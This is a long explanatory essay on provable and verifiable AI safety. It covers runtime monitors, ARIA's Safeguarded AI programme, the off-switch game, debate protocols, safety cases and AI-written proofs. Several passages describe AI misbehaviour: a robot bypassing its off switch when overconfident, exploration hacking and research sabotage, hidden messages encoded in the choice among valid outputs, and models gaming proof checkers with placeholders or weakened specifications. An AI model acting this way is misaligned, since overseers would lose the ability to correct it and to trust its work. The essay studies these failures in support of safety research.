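Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they use machine learning and move among people. Companies have a strong financial reason to prove that their cars are safe. They verify properties of the models inside the cars, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson takes this as a sign that such proofs are not achievable in the near term.

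Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be accurate, not exact. It must be a sound over-approximation, a description loose enough to include everything that could really happen. The tank's model only limits the temperature rise to 2°C per minute of heating, rather than predicting the temperature. Physics supports that limit, since a 10-kilowatt heater delivers 600 kilojoules in a minute, which warms 100 litres of water by about 1.4°C.

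The bound fails if somebody drains half the tank. The same heater then adds nearly 3°C a minute, and the approved seven-minute plan takes the water to about 55°C. To catch such failures, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows. After one minute the monitor would read almost 38°C, above the model's maximum of 37°C, and would pass control to a simple backup that turns the heater off.

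She also describes a verifier that looks only a step or two ahead. At 47°C, one more minute of heating cannot take the water above 49°C, so the backup could still turn the heater off in time. At 49°C, it might be too late after another minute, so the backup takes over immediately. The verifier has to prove only that the backup can still prevent harm, not that the AI system's long-term plan is good.

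The proposal's guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. So it was unfair of a commenter on Ammann's post to object that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But a monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, and it needs time to act. It would detect the half-empty tank, but it could not prevent harm when the harm is the first visible sign of a mistake.

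Her other evidence is weaker. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann says, nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error. The robot therefore shows that simple models can be useful, but not that people can make them sound. Errors in its model also have minor consequences, because the robot only loses a point.

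### Has the problem only moved?

In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds said that a world model shifts the problem without solving it, because someone who doubted that an AI system was safe must now be convinced that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time listing what could go wrong and why.

Moving a problem can still make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. An expert could check a page of rules but not millions of weights. The tank's world model has only two rules, no matter how complicated the AI system that plans the heating is. Every approach to AI safety has to make some assumptions about the world, and moving the problem also makes these assumptions visible, so that a regulator or a rival can dispute them.

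People are much harder to model than chess. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list everything a person might do, without saying how likely each action is, and that the verifier should check the specification against every action on the list. This can work for a car because nobody can run faster than about 13 metres a second. A pedestrian 13 metres from the road needs at least a second to reach it, so the car can leave itself time to brake. The approach does not work for a chatbot, because a reader can respond to an answer in almost any way, including harmful ones, and a verifier that allowed for all of them would approve no answer.

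Ammann accepts much of this. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. She recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and where small disturbances do not grow out of control, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She also says the approach aims to contain a powerful AI system while people use it, not to change its goals.

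The commenter who objected to monitoring had attended the workshop that produced the paper, and had a related frustration with the advocacy. Advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. The commenter admitted that different people often make these two arguments. Still, there is a real gap between them, because a proof about an electricity grid gives no protection from a system that persuades or deceives people through ordinary conversation.

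Ammann has an answer to one form of deception. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an AI system could send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing among them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the verifier also proves that only one schedule meets the requirements, the system can only give that schedule or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work consists of tasks with provably unique answers. Ammann had suggested a weaker rule for other tasks, which limits the number of bits without reducing it to one, but nobody knows how many bits from a very capable system a person can safely read.

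Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a verifier needs a model that accounts for every plan that might.

### What should a DNA synthesiser prove?

The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. A specification for such a machine could take either of these forms:

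For every sequence s that the machine makes, s cannot harm people.

For every sequence s that the machine makes, s is on an approved list.

Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing the first, and said it would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson understood the proposal the same way. He believes the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

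Dickson also objects that nobody could measure the body accurately enough to start the simulation. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant the second specification. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others. The proof would require no biology, since a program can look up a sequence in a list. The difficult part is building a machine that nobody can tamper with.

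The critics' reading has some basis in the 2024 paper, which contains both versions of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". They also describe an AI system that would use a model of how molecules cause disease to assess any sequence and verify that its risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. The first proposal is feasible, but its protection depends entirely on which pathogens are listed. The second could judge new sequences, but it needs much of the biological knowledge that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds say is missing.

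Ammann proposes something in between. She argues that we can show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by checking whether any pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of cell surface only about 100 nanometres in radius, and the task is much smaller than Dickson's. Ammann admits, though, that her wider plan, which includes a stock of antibodies against every sequence that fails the test, is beyond current abilities. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. It covers only one route to harm, so it would miss, for example, a toxin that acts without entering cells.

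Full simulation would also be unnecessary because a proof that uses upper limits does not need exact starting conditions. The proof about the tank, for example, required only that the water start at 35°C or below. This answers Dickson's point about measurement where somebody can find suitable limits, but nobody has found them for the effects of an unknown virus on a whole person.

Dickson also objects that a buyer would not know whether a machine matches the one in the proof or has secret changes or manufacturing faults. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, together with tamper-resistant hardware. Anyone who relies on the proof then has to trust that hardware too.

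Omohundro says people can choose precise but coarse safety criteria, put formal gatekeepers between an AI system and the equipment it controls, and harden infrastructure so that even a malicious AI system cannot do much damage. He does not expect anyone to prove that a large neural network has good intentions. In another comment, he proposes proofs that attackers of a specified kind cannot break a specified rule, for example by extracting a secret key. Similar protection for computer chips could limit how much computing power an AI system gets and whether it can copy itself. These specifications are much easier to write than a definition of harm, but each proof covers only the kinds of attacker that its authors anticipated.

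### Safeguarded AI, 2023–2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, which Dalrymple led as a programme director. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) sets out the beliefs behind it, including that people will eventually be able to build models, open to human inspection, that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. Dalrymple also noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods.

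The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It had three strands: mathematical tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning systems trained to use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so help persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

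ARIA dropped the second strand before its main phase began. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) had invited bids by 1 October 2025 for work running from early 2026 until the end of the programme. In late 2025, ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into the tools, because general AI models were improving so quickly that it saw more value in building tools for them than in training specialised models.

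According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, but let the existing projects finish. The team on one of those projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

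ARIA says it made the change partly because its plan had assumed that AI systems dangerous enough to need a gatekeeper might never become openly available, an assumption it now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason is that the mathematics failed. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose operators use one, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to the others.

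ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, appeared on 20 May. It offers each team about £2.5–3.5 million to build important software and prove its main security properties, with AI systems doing much of the proof work. In each eight-week cycle, the teams build and verify for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing what happened and choosing the next target. ARIA includes the attackers because a specification may be incomplete or may omit ways real attackers get in. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

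Cybersecurity avoids most of the difficulties with world models. An attacker on a network can only send bits, so a proof can cover every possible sequence of bits without predicting what attackers will do. The proof still needs a model of the hardware, but not of human bodies or minds. ARIA keeps the problem this simple by excluding attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or use physical side channels. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

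The new focus also leaves the most ambitious claim of 2024 largely untested, because a proof that a program handles every message correctly does not limit the probability of harm in the outside world. Ammann still wants the programme's tools to express an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. For a water heater, doing nothing means staying off. But switching off an AI system that already balances an electricity grid could cause a blackout, so somebody would first have to decide what doing nothing means for that system.

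## Can informal mathematical and philosophical proofs fill the gap?

ARIA's programme now concentrates on properties of software, which proof tools can handle. Researchers who want guarantees about an AI system's goals or honesty have mostly used informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical or philosophical prose that people check. Mathematicians relied on such proofs for more than two thousand years before proof assistants existed, so they can be valuable without a mechanical check.

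Neither Dougherty nor Shah argued at length that informal proofs could make AI safe, so the argument has to come from the people who write such proofs. They usually replace a vague idea with a quantity in a small model, prove a theorem about the model, and argue in prose that real people and machines are similar enough to the model for the theorem to matter. For example, "what the person wants" might become a number U for each action a machine could take. Nobody can measure U for a real person, so a verification tool couldn't check a real machine against it, but a reader can still follow a proof about U.

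### Russell's "provably beneficial" machines

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes three principles for the design of AI systems:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
- The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
- The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

He also sketches the kind of theorem he would like researchers to prove one day. Its premises describe a machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the outside world, and what the learning algorithms inside them optimise. Russell leaves some further conditions blank. The conclusion is that the machine will very probably behave almost as well, from a human point of view, as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. If V is the value of its behaviour to people and V* is the best value such a machine could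 achieve, the theorem has roughly this form, for small numbers δ and ε:

P(V* − V ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

Dougherty and Shah classified this project differently. Dougherty thought Russell was aiming for formally specifiable safety, because the three principles are a proposed specification that researchers could later make precise and computable. Shah took the same book as evidence that Russell's research centre was aiming for informal proofs.

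The text mostly supports Shah. The template's premises resemble an engineering specification, and tools might one day handle parts of them, but its conclusion is about value to humans, which no program can yet compute. Dougherty himself complained that Russell never discusses how to turn a mathematical specification into working code. Russell instead turns to machines that infer people's goals from their behaviour, and the theorems in that research are about simplified models. Dougherty's reading fits Russell's later work better, since Russell co-authored the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which calls for specifications that a verifier can use.

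Dougherty also worried that somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable, since the template is a family of theorems, one for each value of ε. Like Yudkowsky, he preferred solutions without such a threshold, although he conceded that Russell worries less about a single fatal mistake than about people gradually losing the ability to run their own affairs.

The choice of ε also means little until someone says what the probability refers to. Suppose ε is one in a thousand and a company runs a million copies of a machine. If each copy fails independently, about a thousand will fail, and people may be able to deal with them. If the probability instead refers to how training turns out, and all the copies share one trained network, there is a 99.9% chance that none will fail and a 0.1% chance that they all will.

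### A robot with an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), Russell and three colleagues proved a small theorem in the spirit of his principles. The paper considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or presses its off switch. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's designers built it to maximise U, but it doesn't know what U is.

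Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its three options then have these expected values:

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm. Even a robot that is 95% sure the action would do good should wait, since waiting is worth 9.5 and acting at once is worth 9.

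The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting in the first example would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. The paper also discusses an earlier approach, which changed the robot's goals directly so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

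Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than acting at once. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth only 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.5, so the robot has a reason to bypass the switch.

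In general, if the person's error rate is e and the robot's confidence that the action is good is p, waiting is best only when:

e < p < 1 − e

If the person misjudges 20% of the time, the robot waits for permission when it is between 20% and 80% confident that its action is good. Below that range it switches itself off, and above it the robot acts without permission. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees good behaviour only when the person judges perfectly, and nobody does.

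In the paper's own model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, rather than erring at a flat 20%. The probability that she allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β gives an error rate of 20% when the stakes are 10, the rate is about 6% at stakes of 20 and 1.5% at stakes of 30. A robot that is 95% sure would then bypass the switch at stakes of 20 but wait at 30. This improvement depends on people judging the most important actions best, but a very capable system's most consequential plans may be the ones people find hardest to understand.

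Deferring is also not always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain about U, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide.

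Later work has generalized the theorem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The example of the robot that was 95% sure shows that uncertainty alone is not enough.

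The theorem also makes a more basic assumption, that the robot's goal is whatever the person values. It gives no guarantee about a system whose training produced a different goal, however uncertain that system is. It also takes the robot's probabilities as given. If a robot is 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60%, it will act at once and average 2 instead of 4, because the person gets no chance to stop it in the 40% of cases where the action is harmful.

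### Two debaters and a judge

The off switch is useful only if a person can tell whether an action is good. AI debate is a proposed way to help people judge work too difficult for them to assess alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. In one example, an AI system writes a long change to a program, and a second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. They narrow the disagreement step by step until it concerns only which version of a library is installed. The judge can check that without reading the rest of the code.

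Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method in 2018. They proved that if the debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge with limited abilities could settle far harder questions by judging a debate than by working alone. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which supports a false claim but contains a flaw that neither side can find.

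Suppose one debater, Alice, falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. The test doesn't reveal the factors, though, and no known method would find them in a reasonable time on today's computers. Under the original rules Bob has to say which claim is false, so he will probably lose even though he is right. Obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in experiments.

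*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The further off he was in that direction, the larger her reward. In the last round, a person's judgement decides whether Bob's estimate was right.

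Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 0.01.

The main theorem guarantees that an honest prover earns at least a known minimum on average, whatever the estimator does, as long as the prover can answer every smaller question and its argument is stable. It also guarantees that for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low without needing much more computation than the prover does. If training reaches the best strategies and the conditions hold for nearly all questions, the prover will therefore answer nearly all questions correctly.

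How much extra work Bob needs to do depends on how many smaller claims Alice makes in each round. The bound on this work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, so Bob may need less in practice, but the theorem guarantees a reasonable amount of work only when q is small.

### Why stability matters

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts have little effect on its conclusion. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the result. But an argument with 99 steps that must all be right fails if any one of them is wrong.

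The paper measures this with a number ρ. If the probability of each smaller claim is off by at most x, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ times x. ρ is 66/17 (about 3.9) for the 66 studies and 99 for the chain. A prover who knows the right answer but can support it only with an unstable argument will lose, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

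Debate handles a body of medical evidence better than it would handle a mathematical proof, such as the proof of its own main theorem, because a proof usually depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require a Lean proof for each mathematical claim and use debate for the rest.

In October 2026, four of the six researchers published a stronger result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their debate, Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

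Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug when in fact most do not. At most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and checking one at random would find a false one with a probability of at least 17/66, or about 26%. If she says that exactly 50 support it, one false claim could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. He therefore objects, and Alice loses.

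If each study's reliability depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the lowest level, but nobody has to check them all. If ρ is at most 4 at each of the three levels, a single debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once.

The new guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the old one held only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. In their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that an average guarantee was the strongest anyone could prove, but the new protocol showed otherwise within three months.

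Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer human judgements than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but uses no information about how they reach their answers. Researchers who want to handle less stable arguments must therefore give up the black-box assumption. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any question a circuit of a million logic gates could answer, the judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits of the debate.

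All the theorems about these protocols treat the person's verdict on the last small question as correct by definition. If people reliably misjudge some kinds of question, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards one, and the theorems provide no way to detect the error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

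### What a proof on paper is good for

Debate research shows how informal proofs can guide design. A theorem about debate between computationally unlimited debaters seemed promising until the problem of obfuscated arguments showed how much the result depended on that assumption. Attempts to fix the problem led to the idea of stability, which developers can use to identify questions that debate is likely to handle well. Developers can also compare two protocols and prefer the one with the stronger guarantee. None of this required a specification of good behaviour that software could use.

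The off-switch game is useful in a similar way. People had argued in general terms about whether an intelligent machine would resist being turned off. With the model, they can ask how confident the machine is, how often its supervisor makes mistakes, and whether the machine's confidence is justified. Someone who rejects the conclusion can say which assumption they think is wrong.

Human checkers miss errors, however. According to the revised paper on prover-estimator debate, an earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it. In the acknowledgements, the team also thanks Lean for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, so they had some mechanical help. A complete proof in Lean would have been safer, but it could not have shown whether the corrected definition describes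 arguments that people ought to trust.

Philosophical arguments are even harder to check, because a word can change its meaning between one premise and the next:

- A machine that satisfies people's preferences benefits them.
- This app satisfies people's preferences, since they open it every hour.
- Therefore the app benefits them.

The first premise is plausible if "preferences" means what people want after careful thought, and the second is plausible if it means what they actually choose. A formal language would require a single definition of the word, and one of the premises would then look doubtful. A careful reader can catch this mistake in a three-line argument but may miss it in a much longer one.

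A correct proof may still not apply to the network that a developer trains. The off-switch theorem is about a robot that maximises expected value, and the debate theorems are about strategies in a game. Developers adjust millions of weights in the hope of producing something similar. Nobody has proved that the resulting network meets the specification, and for these properties nobody knows how to state what such a proof would have to show about the weights.

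### Arguments that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, studies heuristic arguments, which might come closer to working for real networks. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated unless there is a known reason not to. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone notices a connection it left out. ARC wants to make these arguments precise enough for a computer to carry out.

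The small transformers in the section on neural networks show why this might help. In one example, the right answer led by 3 points, but a proof could not guarantee that it would stay ahead, because the proof had to allow for ten unexplained parts of the network each reducing the lead by 0.5. If each part is instead equally likely to raise or lower the lead by 0.5, independently of the others, the right answer loses its lead only if at least eight of the ten parts lower it. The probability of that is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%.

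This estimate is far more informative than the proof, but it relies on the ten parts being independent. If they all respond to the same feature of the input, they may move together, which would raise the probability of losing the lead to 50%. Unusual inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker are especially likely to cause this. Heuristic arguments therefore give up certainty, but they can provide estimates for systems too complicated for useful proofs. They don't solve the specification problem, because someone still has to decide which quantity to estimate.

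### Safety cases

In practice, developers have to combine theorems with tests and expert judgement. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence that supports them, such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence is sufficient. A formal proof can be one piece of evidence among many.

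Traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and known failure modes, but AI developers often discover what a system can do only after training it. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model after the company has written its safety case. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers compare the system with whatever people used before. According to Lee and colleagues, these conditions move safety cases away from strict deduction and towards statistics and comparison.

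Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how debate theorems might fit into such an argument. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for research and worries that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper before the company resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

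- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
- An agent that plays this well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
- The share of errors stays small during use, because training continues.
- The company can tolerate that many errors without an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch calls for two mathematical proofs. One would show that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power. The other would show that debate gives nearly the same answers as a calculation, too large ever to run, that explores every possible argument and consults a judge about each. The company would still have to argue that the calculation's answers are true. Buhl and colleagues note that some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may be hard to defend step by step. They also warn that a debater could define a word differently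 in different parts of an argument, as in the example of the app. The judge might not notice, because she sees only the last small claim.

The sketch's weakest part is its link to the trained system. Its claim that ordinary training can find the right strategies relies on a result about much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table. Training could also fail because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to rule this out. They list several ideas, including using heuristic explanations of the network to judge whether training has really finished. They give no evidence for their assumption that the calculation is stable, or for their assumption that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, which they call mostly a hunch.

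The theory helps even here, because it gives researchers a more precise problem. They need evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards it could have earned, a condition they can at least state in terms of a known scoring rule. They don't have to define the vague idea of a model scheming against its developers. This only helps if the scoring rule rewards the right behaviour.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody could yet make a strong argument from their sketch. They would also prefer that a real safety case assign probabilities to its claims. If the four claims were independent and each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. The argument also works only where a few errors do little damage. If a single error could be disastrous, further training would correct the agent too late.

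Several companies have nevertheless adopted the general approach. According to the sketch, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for departing from the engineering practice it borrows from. Engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly presented theirs as a way to justify releasing a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which sets out how to train the agent and keep training it during use. The sketch also shows what research a company would still need to finish before relying on such an agent.

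## How far do AI-written proofs extend verification?

The seL4 team needed about 20 person-years to verify a kernel that took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Few software companies would put in that much work, and until recently they had no easier option because people had to write the proofs. Language models can now write many of them. Kleppmann (2025) forecasts in *Prediction* that AI will make formal verification mainstream. But a proof is useful only if somebody has specified the right property, so it also matters how well AI systems write specifications.

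### Propose, check, try again

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A language model receives a formal specification with gaps for the program and its proof. It fills these in, and a proof checker either accepts the result or returns error messages. If the result is rejected, the model uses the messages to try again, usually up to five times in this study. It can change the program as well as the proof, for example by choosing a simpler algorithm that is easier to reason about.

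Nobody has to trust whoever wrote a mechanically checked proof, whether a person or an AI model. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, points out that if the checker works properly, a model's mistakes can only waste time and computing power. With AI help, he proved a sizeable theorem in Lean, which he had never used before.

A model can sometimes get an answer past the checker without proving the original specification. In Lean, it could use the placeholder "sorry", which lets a file compile with a proof missing. It could also replace a hard specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues therefore search each answer for such workarounds and prevent the model from editing the specification.

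These precautions don't help if the model wrote the specification, because the checker then compares the program only with the model's interpretation of the request. Somebody has to trust that interpretation or check it another way.

### Winning an election for nothing

*Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) introduced FVAPPS, an early benchmark of 4,715 programming exercises of the kind employers set in job interviews. For each exercise, a model must write a program in Lean and prove several theorems about it, typically four. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the theorems by turning each exercise's tests into general properties in Python, and then into Lean.

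Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 30% of 406 theorems from about 100 exercises, and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18%. Each model had up to 50 attempts at each theorem.

In one exercise, a candidate wants every voter's support at the lowest cost. Each voter has a price, but will vote for free once enough others support the candidate. A human volunteer spent ten hours on the program, partly because Lean required a proof that it always finishes, and did not manage to prove any of the theorems.

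*CLEVER* (2025), a later benchmark, shows a far easier solution, a program that always answers 0. The exercise has four theorems:

- The cost is never negative.
- The cost is never more than the sum of all the prices.
- If no voter needs anyone else to join first, the cost is 0.
- For one particular voter who needs nobody else to join first, the cost is 0.

A program that always answers 0 satisfies all four theorems, with a one-line proof for each, because none of them requires the money to be enough to win everyone's vote. High scores on FVAPPS may therefore partly reflect weak specifications.

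### Success rates in three languages

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models. Dafny and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write the proof itself.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
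| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Models have improved quickly. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, where the model only has to verify existing code, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1 about a year later.

The team also read a random sample of the successful answers. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the model proved something other than what the exercise's author intended.

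Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *P³* (2026) argues that such exercises provide little evidence about real software, where several functions share data and must keep it consistent.

### Whole projects

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 43 complete projects, including distributed systems and blockchain code. They translated each project into Lean and reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

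GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, finished 27 of the 43 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs.

GPT-5.5 did much better on individual specifications, proving 87.3% of them. The ones it didn't prove often depend on facts about the whole project. In a banking program, for example, an agent might have to discover that the total of all balances never changes, prove that every function preserves this total, and then use the result in many other proofs. In the other agents' runs, specifications passed about 84% of the time when they needed no such intermediate results, but only about 51% of the time when they needed a chain of four or more.

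Some of the agents' successes again revealed gaps in the specifications. In five cases, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The new programs were correct but less efficient, and no specification covered speed. The agents also tried forbidden shortcuts. On 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, the grader rejected the model's work as cheating.

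Ye and colleagues also let agents challenge the benchmark by submitting a proof that no program can meet a given specification. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method finds impossible specifications, but it cannot find a wrong specification that a program can meet, such as the one in the election exercise.

Donaldson expects AI to help with maintenance as well. The seL4 team needed about a person-year to re-verify its kernel after adding one feature. He cites growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs after such changes. He is less hopeful about methods that automatically search a huge number of cases, because a capable language model doesn't reduce the number of cases. The neural network verifiers described earlier have this problem, so AI-written proofs may help much more with ordinary programs than with trained networks.

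### HighVoltage and Keystone

HighVoltage is an attempt by Galois and the company Math, Inc. to verify software that people already rely on, the WireGuard handshake in the Linux kernel. WireGuard encrypts traffic between computers, and the handshake is the step in which two computers agree on secret keys. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the team wants to prove that about 1,200 lines of C follow the protocol's specification and are free of memory errors. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded the project.

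Verifying 1,200 lines at the seL4 team's rate would take roughly two to three person-years. HighVoltage aims to do it in days or weeks. Galois is working in Rocq with well-established tools, while Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean with newer ones. The project promises either a finished proof or a detailed account of what prevented one. Neither had been announced on its web page by late August 2026.

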